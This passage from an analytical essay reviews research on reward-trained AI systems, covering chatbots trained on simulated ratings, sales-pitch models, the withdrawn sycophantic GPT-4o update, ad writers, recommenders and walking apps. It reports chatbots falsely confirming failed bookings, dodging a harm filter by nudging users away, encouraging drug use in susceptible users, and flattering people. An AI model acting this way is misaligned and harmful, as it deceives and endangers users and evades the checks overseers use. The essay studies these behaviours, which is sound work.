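In the therapy setting, users describe a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft, and want the chatbot to support it. In the booking setting, the chatbot tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. In the advice setting, users are undecided about something risky, such as taking up smoking. Those who do it enjoy it and tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. In the political setting, users ask questions that reveal their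 views.

Language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up, and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. A training method called KTO then made the chatbot more likely to give replies like those in the first group and less likely to give replies like those in the second. The updated chatbot held a new batch of conversations, and the cycle continued until the ratings stopped rising.

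Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged therapy users' urges, left out the risks in the advice setting, and agreed with even the most extreme political views. In the booking setting, it stopped mentioning the error, falsely told some users that their booking had succeeded, and tried to talk others out of the trip, for instance by bringing up the weather in New York. Training also made Google's Gemma 2 models behave much more harmfully, including one with 27 billion parameters, which is still small by 2026 standards.

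The training explains much of the sophistication that makes these replies look like the work of something that understands people. KTO explores only by sampling replies from the model, which had already learned from human text what encouragement and excuses sound like. Training then reinforced the replies that got good ratings. Hammer orchids arose through similar selection, but here the variants came from a model that had already learned from human writing.

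Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by having another model, GPT-4o mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. These nudges got past the filter more easily than the false confirmations had, and training reinforced whatever got past it. This is the kind of selection that Kumar and Garrabrant warned about, and it doesn't require a model of the judge either.

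The false confirmations would be better evidence for level 4 if they depended on what users knew. Researchers could show the user the error message in half of the conversations and tell the chatbot that the user has seen it. If the chatbot represents users' beliefs, it should stop claiming success to these users, even if its training included no such cases, but if it has only learned that confirmations earn high ratings, it will probably keep claiming success.

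### Finding the few susceptible users

Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user, because not every user of a therapy chatbot would reward it for encouraging a harmful habit. Susceptible users rewarded this encouragement, while the others gave better ratings to appropriate advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else.

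This may seem surprising, because an agent that maximizes average reward gains very little from adapting to rare users. Selecting conversations with extreme ratings probably helped the chatbot learn to do so. The training used only the top-rated sixteenth of conversations and the bottom-rated sixteenth, an eighth of the total. Susceptible users' conversations would tend to fall into the top group when the chatbot encouraged them and into the bottom group when it didn't. If all their conversations fell into these two groups, they would supply 2 in every 12.5 training examples, or 16%, which is eight times their 2% share of the population.

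However, each conversation began with notes about the user that included character traits, so the chatbot didn't have to discover who was susceptible by observing people over time. Williams and colleagues had another language model write these notes and told it to make susceptible users seem gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others seem independent. The chatbot never received the same notes twice, so it had to generalize across wordings. But a simple text classifier could probably have done that by looking for phrases about trusting the therapist or following suggestions without question.

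Williams and colleagues had a similar worry and tried other cues. In one version, the only cue was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, so the notes might mention a lucky red armband or a blue stress ball. The chatbot learned to encourage the red group faster than it had learned to encourage the gullible one. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may make a safety-trained model more careful, so that it tries fewer harmful replies. If so, the model's existing knowledge of gullible people initially slowed it in learning to exploit them.

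Colours are connected to susceptibility only through the reward. The rule "encourage people who like red" is a response regularity (level 1), and it worked at least as well as a rule based on psychology. Neither version shows that the chatbot understood why some users reward encouragement.

In the most demanding version, both groups had identical starting descriptions, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they responded during the conversation. After training, its replies were harmful in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. If the groups were equally large, someone could guess a user's group correctly about 78% of the time from whether the replies were harmful.

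This is better evidence of adaptation to individuals, but unlike the recurrent agents that had to remember a partner's speed, a language model can reread the whole conversation each time it replies. It can follow the rule "if she welcomed a little encouragement, give her more" without a lasting record of the user, because her reaction is still in the text. The results support at least a response regularity, and also a user-type representation if the chatbot combines several weak clues. Williams and colleagues didn't use probes or interventions to look for such a representation in these comparisons.

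### What the model's written reasoning adds

In a further experiment, Williams and colleagues had a chatbot trained with users of whom 10% were susceptible write its reasoning on a scratchpad before replying. They gave it two versions of a man considering taking methamphetamine to stay awake at work, which differed only in his character traits. For the susceptible version, the chatbot wrote that he depended on its guidance and that it had to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back, and then encouraged him to take the drug. For the other version, it wrote about the dangers of a relapse and discouraged him.

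The comparison shows that the user's traits affected both the chatbot's reasoning and its reply. It doesn't clearly show that the chatbot formed a theory of his mind and used it cynically. The notes had already described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, so the scratchpad partly repeated them. The chatbot also praised him as "an amazing taxi driver", although the notes gave his occupation as restaurant owner.

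The chatbot's reasoning could also be badly wrong and still lead to the behaviour that training had rewarded. In another test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain a user would die *if he took* methamphetamine. In one response, the chatbot wrote that the doctors were certain he would die *if he didn't*, and encouraged him to take it. Only one of 20 responses to this user advised against the drug. Williams and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" induced by reinforcement learning, because the chatbot usually justified harmful advice as good for the user.

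The scratchpad was not used in training, and the model was prompted very forcefully to explain its motives. Other research suggests that such explanations may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply. The written reasoning therefore shows that the model can produce psychological explanations, as expected of a system trained on human text, but not that it learned any psychology from the reward or that its replies depend on those explanations.

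### Competing for customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models on a reward closer to the shop's. In their sales task, a model reads an electronics product's Amazon description and writes two pitches. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o mini but each with a different personality, write their thoughts and choose the pitch they prefer. The other tasks use political candidates and voters, or news stories and social media users, instead of products and customers.

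El and Zou trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in two ways. With *rejection fine-tuning*, they discard the losing pitch and train the model to imitate the pitch that won the majority, together with the reasoning the model wrote beforehand. With *text feedback*, the model also learns to predict what each of the 20 customers thought about the two pitches.

The researchers tested the trained models against the original ones on new products, candidates and stories, with simulated audiences as judges. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference. GPT-4o checked the texts for false or misleading claims.

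| Task and model | Win rate, imitation only | Win rate, with text feedback | False or misleading texts: original | After imitation only | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
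| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

The gains were modest, but they carried over to people in the one case El and Zou checked. Human participants preferred the pitches of the Llama model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), nearly the same rate as the simulated customers.

False claims increased in most cases. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention the material. But the percentages make the increases sound large because few claims were false to begin with. El and Zou's summary gives a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, or about three more misleading pitches among 1,024 products. It also pairs this rise with a 6.3% gain in sales that came from the other Llama model, whose misleading pitches rose by only 5.7%.

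False claims didn't always go with winning, either. When Qwen learned by imitation, its misleading pitches rose by more than half, but its sales barely increased. Llama made fewer false claims on social media after training but still won more readers. Most of El and Zou's results fit the general trade-off they describe between success and honesty, but these two cases suggest that audiences weren't simply rewarding lies.

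Imitating winning texts seems to be enough to achieve most of the gains. Averaged over the two models, imitation alone achieved 98% of the gain from text feedback in sales and 83% in each of the other tasks. In direct competition, models trained with text feedback beat those trained by imitation by an average of only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points.

Modeling individual customers also wouldn't help the seller much in this task, because it doesn't know who they are and writes one pitch for all of them. It can't do better than appeal to their average taste. It has to apply what it learned to new products, but a general style, such as mentioning high-quality materials, might be enough. A useful control would be to train the same models on pitches chosen by a crude rule, such as picking the more enthusiastic one. If these models won as often as the ones trained on customers' choices, the latter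 would have learned little from those choices beyond enthusiasm.

Text feedback trains a model to predict people's reactions, but El and Zou put that prediction into the training on purpose, so any predictive response model (level 3) it produces is not implicit. The small extra gain suggests that such predictions helped a little in elections and social media and hardly at all in sales.

### Whether reward changes the model of the user

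Both experiments measured the models' outputs, not their internal representations. To separate the effect of training on reward from that of training on text, researchers would have to measure a model's representation of its users before and after training on people's reactions. No study found so far does this, though several come close.

*Represented but misread* (2026) examined how models represent the authorship of a text before and after post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. It trained probes on the original models and applied them to the post-trained ones. The probes still worked almost as well on activity at the words of the text, losing at most 0.15, averaged across models, on a scale that measures the distance between two groups in units of their typical spread. But post-training had reorganized the information at the point where the model forms its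 answer, and in four of six model families that information had become harder to read for at least one set of texts.

If information about users works the same way, training a model on sales might leave its representation of a user who worries largely intact and change only how that representation affects the assistant's next message. That would fit the idea that reward selects from what the model has already learned. But authorship is a different property from a user's tendency to worry, and post-training usually includes imitating example answers as well as reward.

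*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares the training stages more closely. It examines the direction in a network's activity that signals whether somebody is testing the model. This direction changed markedly when the original model was trained to imitate example answers, then stayed almost the same through training on preferences and on reasoning, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means identical. Post-training as a whole made the signal easier to read. Training on preferences could still have changed how strongly the model used the signal.

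Post-training may also make models worse at predicting users. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trained models to write the user's side of a conversation. Models that started as plain text predictors generally imitated people better than those that started as finished assistants, especially in style and in ending the conversation at the right time. Both kinds were about equally good at sticking to the user's role and intention. The difference may reflect an assistant's writing habits rather than a loss of knowledge about users.

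Rewarding a model directly for its answers about people's minds can improve those answers. *BASIS* (2026) rewarded a model for correctly inferring a user's beliefs and profile, and the model got better at inferring both. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved performance on theory-of-mind questions more than imitation did. On one of its two benchmarks, the gains were larger for intentions and desires than for beliefs.

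*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title even though the models improved greatly on the kinds of question used in training. Models trained on questions with up to three layers of belief (what Anne thinks Bob thinks Sally thinks) also improved greatly on questions with four. But those questions came from the same set of puzzles, so the models could have improved by learning a method for solving such puzzles. If a reward that explicitly depends on beliefs can produce a narrow skill, a reward for sales, which depends on beliefs only through purchases, could do so even more easily.

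### The missing experiment

Researchers could remove the pretraining confound by giving the same human-produced reward to a learner that had no human data. They could compare a language model with a randomly initialized network by having both serve the same shop's customers, with the same observations and one point per sale.

The network with random weights couldn't write its own messages. If it typed letters and spaces at random, it would produce "free returns" about once in 150 quadrillion attempts. Both learners would therefore have to choose from a list of, say, 1,000 messages that people had written. A message about free returns would already mean something to the language model, but to the other network it would be an arbitrary string whose effects it had to learn from sales. The list would contain some of its writers' psychology, but both learners would have the same options.

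Researchers would test both networks before and after training. They could use probes to look for user types and, as Garg recommends, compare the results with a baseline classifier trained only on the customers' clicks. They could then introduce the false "sold out" label and see which learner immediately corrected the customers who believed it and wanted the jacket. Another pair of learners should train on shuffled rewards, so that they receive as many sales but the sales are unrelated to what each customer did. Any change that also appears in that pair comes from training in general rather than from people's reactions.

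If the network without human data passed the test with the false label, reward alone would have produced something close to a mental-state model. If it sold as many jackets as the language model but failed that test, that would show that selling well in this shop doesn't require such a model. If it failed at both, the result would be harder to interpret, because the network might only have needed more customers to learn from.

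None of the small agents in the Overcooked, recommender and steering experiments learned directly from real people's reactions. An experiment with simulated customers played by language models would be a cheap next step, but it would show only what an agent can learn about simulated customers. Williams and colleagues say that repeatedly deploying their chatbots to collect feedback from real people would have been very costly and might have raised ethical problems. Letting a network choose among approved messages about jackets would be much less risky than letting it give advice about drugs, but a shop would still have to accept lost sales while the network learned.

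## Deployed systems that maximize sales, ratings and wellbeing measures

Companies and health researchers have already trained programs on the reactions of real people, sometimes on a scale that no laboratory experiment could match. Outsiders can rarely inspect the commercial programs, but they can use a developer's description of what a program receives and stores to infer limits on the information it could have about anyone. Live tests show how much reward the program earns within those limits.

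### Ads that people click on

An advertiser on Facebook can type an ad and get suggested rewordings from a language model. The advertiser chooses up to five versions, and Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing ones more often. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they trained this model on clicks.

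They started with a small Llama 2 model that had learned to imitate a set of curated ads. For the reward, they used old campaigns in which advertisers had written several versions of an ad themselves. Within each campaign they compared versions with the same image, title and target audience, so that only the main text differed. Every version had at least 2,000 views. This gave them about 7 million pairs of texts, and in each pair they marked the one with the higher click rate as better. They then trained a separate reward model to give each text a score r, using the formula

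P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A text that scores 1 point higher than another should win 73% of the time. The reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time on pairs it had not seen.

That is only a little better than tossing a coin, but some of the errors are due to chance variation in clicks. Suppose two texts have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.3%, and each has 2,000 views. The worse text will get more clicks about 29% of the time, so even a perfect judge would match the click results for only about 71% of such pairs.

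Jiang and colleagues next trained the language model with reinforcement learning to write higher-scoring texts, with penalties for length and for drifting too far from the starting model. When they trained it for too long, the scores kept rising but the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers therefore used a second reward model and some human judgements to help choose a version from earlier in the training. The language model had learned to write what the reward model scored highly, even when those scores were mistaken, and nothing in the training could teach it that such texts would put real readers off.

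Between February and April 2024, 34,849 American advertisers randomly received either the new model or the one that only imitated ads, and they created about 640,000 ad versions. After adjusting for each advertiser's past results, Jiang and colleagues found that the new model raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3% (p = 0.03). Given their standard error, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%.

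Some of that gain may come from advertisers creating more versions of their ads, rather than from better writing. Advertisers who had the new model created an average of 19.9 versions each, compared with 16.8 for the others. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the model's suggestions. But extra versions also give the delivery system more to choose from, and it can find the most popular one just by counting clicks.

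The language model stores nothing about the people who see the ads. It receives the advertiser's text and writes versions of it, and everyone shown a given version sees the same text. The reward model scores only the text. So neither model can represent a type of user (level 2), let alone an individual's beliefs, and the most they could have learned is what Facebook users in general tend to click on.

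Jiang and colleagues also trained the system only once, on past campaigns, and didn't update it during the test with clicks on its own ads. They note that a version that kept learning could adapt to new trends. The system learned from clicks instead of purchases because purchases are rare and therefore a noisy signal. Response regularities (level 1) about wording are enough to explain its success, although it may also have drawn on something richer from its original training.

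### Recommenders that keep a history

A recommender chooses for one person at a time, so information about that person is more useful to it. *RecoMind* (2025) explains that traditional recommenders show the items with the highest predicted chance of an immediate click or similar reaction. This works well in the short term but can make recommendations narrow and repetitive, because it doesn't account for what keeps people using the service.

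In 2019, Google researchers described one of the best-known alternatives, a YouTube video recommender they had trained with a model-free method. A recurrent network condensed the sequence of videos a person had watched into a list of numbers, the *user state*, which the recommender used to choose what to show next. Two people looking at the same page could therefore get different recommendations if they had watched different videos the week before.

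This is a user-type representation (level 2) in a working product. The engineers provided a place to store it but left training to determine what the numbers meant. In a live test, one refinement of the training method increased viewing time by just under 1%. Viewing time isn't enough to determine whether the user state also contains a predictive response model (level 3).

RecoMind's developers wanted a recommender that plans for a whole session instead of the next click. They trained it in a simulated environment and transferred to it what an existing production model had learned, so its training relied on a model of users' reactions that engineers had built beforehand. Dezfouli and colleagues similarly trained their adversary against a network that predicted people's choices. RecoMind's developers report that it improved in-session metrics, but this doesn't show that reward alone would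 have produced a model of users' reactions.

Designers sometimes also build knowledge of human psychology into the system. In *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026), a language model uses a user's history to choose content categories, avoiding those the user has seen too often. A reinforcement learning agent then picks items from these categories. Because the designers have instructed the language model to prevent overexposure, the agent doesn't have to learn from falling reward that people get bored.

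### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

ChatGPT's users can give each reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. OpenAI used this feedback to help train an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which it released in April 2025. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model had become too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

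OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to how the model uses information about a user from earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI has not shown that the ratings alone would have caused the problem.

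The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, although OpenAI doesn't report by how much. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' impressions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the problem, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. If a user gives a thumbs up to a response that encourages her to quit her job, the reward records her approval but not any regret she may feel about quitting a month later.

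In this episode, the model may have learned what each user wanted to hear, since it seemed to respond to people's individual emotions, feeding one person's anger and another's doubts. This would require at least a representation of user types, and perhaps something like a mental-state model (level 4).

The other reading is that the model had only become more likely to agree with everyone. Suppose one user writes that her sister's behaviour is unforgivable, and another writes that his job application is probably hopeless. A model that endorses whatever feeling a message expresses will fuel her anger and validate his doubts. It has to recognize the feelings in the text, which language models could do long before this update, but it doesn't have to know what either person hopes to hear. The man was probably hoping for reassurance, and a model that knew this would have disagreed with him.

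The second reading seems more likely, though the evidence is thin. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce much of the harm quickly. If these general instructions worked as intended, that would fit a general tendency to agree, although they could also have made the model less likely to use detailed information about its users. OpenAI has also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly. If the model had relied on detailed information about each user, memory should have made more of a difference, unless a single conversation already provided enough of it.

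A direct test would have two people submit the same mediocre poem. The model's memory would record that one enjoys praise and that the other always gives praise a thumbs down and asks for blunt criticism. The model would praise the first and criticize the second if it represented what each user wants to hear, but it would praise both if it had only a general tendency to agree. Outsiders can't run this test on the April version because OpenAI has withdrawn it, and they never had access to its internal activity.

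### HeartSteps and its one-number model of habituation

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk. Five times a day, it decides whether to send a suggestion that suits the user's current situation. Too many suggestions may make users start ignoring them, so the app has to weigh the steps a suggestion might prompt now against the user's response to later ones.

In the first HeartSteps trial, the app sent suggestions at random to 37 adults over six weeks. According to *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*, a protocol for a later study, participants took 24% more steps after a suggestion than when they got none, but the effect wasn't consistently maintained. A six-week study of motivational text messages to students, part of the DIAMANTE project, also found that an initial benefit faded.

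*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm for the second version of the app, which was designed for people with mildly raised blood pressure. The algorithm extends the bandit algorithms that a shop might use to choose among front pages. The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps a person takes in the next 30 minutes. The app observes her location, the temperature, her recent steps, how variable her walking usually is at that time of day and how much she uses the app.

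It also keeps a number called the *dosage*, which it updates at every decision time:

new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + (1 if the app has sent a suggestion since the last decision, otherwise 0)

Each suggestion raises the dosage by 1, and about half of that increase remains after 14 decision times, or nearly three days. If somebody gets a suggestion at every decision time, her dosage climbs towards 20. With two a day, it settles at around 8. Messages that the app sends to people who have been sitting for a long time also raise the dosage.

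Each night, the app estimates how much a suggestion would increase the person's walking over the next half-hour in various situations. It also estimates how much raising her dosage would reduce her later walking. The greater the chance that the immediate benefit exceeds the later loss, the more likely the app is to send the suggestion. It keeps the probability of sending away from 0 and 1 so that it continues to learn.

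To estimate the later loss, the app uses a planning model in which suggestions affect the future only through the dosage. HeartSteps therefore contains a predictive response model (level 3), but a very small one that its designers added on purpose. It represents habituation with a single number, the dosage, which depends only on what the app has sent. Two people who have received the same messages have the same dosage, even if one enjoys them and the other is sick of them. The app can learn that high dosages reduce one person's response more than another's, but only gradually, from noisy step counts.

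The app makes five decisions a day for 90 days, which is only 450 per person, and people may stop using it before it has learned much by trial and error. Liao and colleagues therefore used data from the first trial to choose the value 0.95 and to give the app reasonable starting estimates. With so little data, a crude model of people can substitute for experience the app will never get.

In tests on simulated versions of the 37 people from the first trial, the algorithm earned more reward for 29 of them than a bandit algorithm that considers only the next half-hour. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence that the dosage variable helps, because the simulated people's responses depended on dosage by design and the new algorithm also included other improvements.

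In early results from eight real people, one participant who had responded very well to suggestions began to respond less around 10 July, but the app didn't start sending fewer until about 16 July. Another participant didn't respond to suggestions at all, and the app still sent them with a probability of 20% to 40%. Liao and colleagues concluded that the estimate of later losses needed improvement. A person watching the first participant might have asked whether the messages were becoming tiresome, but the app had no direct measure of that.

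The eight participants took an average of 125 more steps in the half-hour after each decision time than they had during a first week without suggestions. The trial had no control group, so the novelty of the app or the kind of people who volunteer for such a trial may explain some of this increase.

### Whether HeartSteps really personalized

An algorithm that makes partly random choices can appear, by chance, to have learned something about a person. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues checked for this in *Did we personalize?* (2023), using data from 91 HeartSteps users. They looked for users for whom the app almost always predicted that suggestions would help more in one kind of situation than in another. They then ran the algorithm 500 times on simulated versions of the users, in which suggestions helped equally in both situations, and counted how often the same pattern appeared.

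The variability of a person's walking passed this test. It consistently affected the app's predictions for 39 of the 60 users with enough data, more than in any of the 500 simulations. Location also passed, with 7 of 12 users. But how much a person used the app consistently affected the predictions for only 4 of 43 users, fewer than in the simulations.

The designers had expected app use to matter, and it comes closest of the three features to measuring a person's interest in the program. The other two features, which passed, describe her routine and whereabouts. Her interest may still matter, because the number of screens she opens may be a poor measure of it. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the designers might reconsider how they define app use.

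The study supports the claim that HeartSteps learned different things about different people, which is a user-type representation made up of a few numbers per person. It doesn't measure how many extra steps this personalization produced. Because designers chose every feature and wrote the formula that combines them, any implicit model had very little room to develop.

### A much larger walking trial

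In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) report a trial in which Google randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to four groups. One group received no extra messages. The other three received one message a day for 60 days, from a library of about 155. The messages covered six themes, such as planning, the benefits of exercise and the opportunities that other people provide, and arrived in the morning or afternoon.

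The random group got a random theme at a random time. For the fixed group, the choice depended on a psychological survey about what stopped each person from exercising. Suppose someone scored 2 out of 5 on planning and 4 on each of the other five themes. The program would subtract each score from 5, giving a barrier of 3 for planning and 1 for each other theme. Three-eighths of that person's messages would then be about planning, compared with one-sixth in the random group.

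A bandit algorithm chose the fourth group's messages, learning which of the 12 combinations of theme and time would most increase a person's steps over the next 24 hours. It used the person's age, weight and survey answers, their steps before the trial and during the past week, the messages they had recently received and any thumbs up or down they had given them. Google retrained it every week on all the data collected so far from the group, so unlike Meta's ad writer, it kept learning from real reactions.

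Lee and colleagues analysed the 7,711 people who met the entry requirements and had enough step data. These are the estimated differences in average daily steps, after allowing for how much people walked before the trial:

| Learning algorithm compared with | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | +296 | +210 |
| Random messages | +218 | +147 |
| Messages based on the survey | +238 | +135 |

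All the differences in the first month were statistically significant. In the second month, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the main test, only the difference between the learning group and the group without messages was significant. The learning group walked about 5,600 steps a day before the trial, so 210 extra steps is an increase of less than 4%. The advantage seems to have shrunk, but a separate analysis of the daily figures showed no clear difference in trend between these two groups.

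The survey-based messages had no detectable benefit over random ones. In the second month, the two groups differed by only 12 steps a day. This was a rare real-world test of a psychological model that designers built by hand from people's own accounts of their motives, and the model failed. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to surveying people only once, when their circumstances changed from day to day. Another possibility is that the messages addressed the right problem but couldn't solve it, as when a message about opportunities to exercise goes to someone who has nowhere pleasant to walk.

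The learning algorithm had the same survey answers, but its most influential inputs were people's steps before the trial, their weight and age, followed by their steps on the previous day. This suggests that simple facts about people were more useful than their answers about motivation. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the method of measuring influence tends to favour inputs with many possible values, such as weight, over answers on a five-point scale. Even so, the algorithm could have produced these results by learning only how people's responses varied with the information that engineers supplied. Its objective covered only the next 24 hours, so it did not reward predicting whether a message would make somebody less responsive the following week.

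Smaller studies also suggest modest benefits. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions to Reduce Sedentary Behavior and Promote Physical Activity*, a review of adaptive walking programs for people with chronic diseases, found 14 studies, only half of which measured activity objectively. Three randomized trials gave preliminary evidence of a benefit. *MoveMentor* is a protocol for a trial of a digital assistant that combines a bandit algorithm with real-time data, and it reports no results.

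### How much a better model of people would add

These systems show that developers can get useful results from fairly shallow information about people. Meta increased clicks with a program that had no information about the person reading the ad, and Google increased walking with one that relied mainly on steps, weight and age. But a gain over a weak alternative doesn't show how large a system's regret is. A 4% increase in steps could be nearly all that any message can achieve, or a small part of what somebody who understood the user could achieve.

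None of these trials compares a shallow system with one that has a richer model of people but is otherwise the same. The trials of walking programs mostly compare personalization with no personalization. For example, Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals*, gave some of their 64 participants adaptive personal step goals and the rest a fixed goal of 10,000 steps. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* presents a richer model, which combines behavioural and psychological measures of ten people from HeartSteps II, a separate year-long trial. But it analyses data already collected in that trial, so it can't show whether an app that used the model would get people to walk more.

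The systems least likely to contain an implicit model of human psychology are also the easiest to inspect. Liao and colleagues published the formulas behind HeartSteps, which have no terms for beliefs or desires. The language models behind ChatGPT and Meta's ads are large enough to contain much more, but neither company's account covers what its model represents about people. Either company could make the missing before-and-after comparison on its own model without changing anything that users see.

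Measuring the practical value of a better model of people would take more participants. Lee and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,392 people per group to detect a difference of 200 steps a day. The required number grows with the inverse square of the difference, so if a better model added only 50 steps, a trial would need 16 times as many people, or about 22,000 per group. Most university researchers couldn't run a trial that large, but companies with millions of users could.
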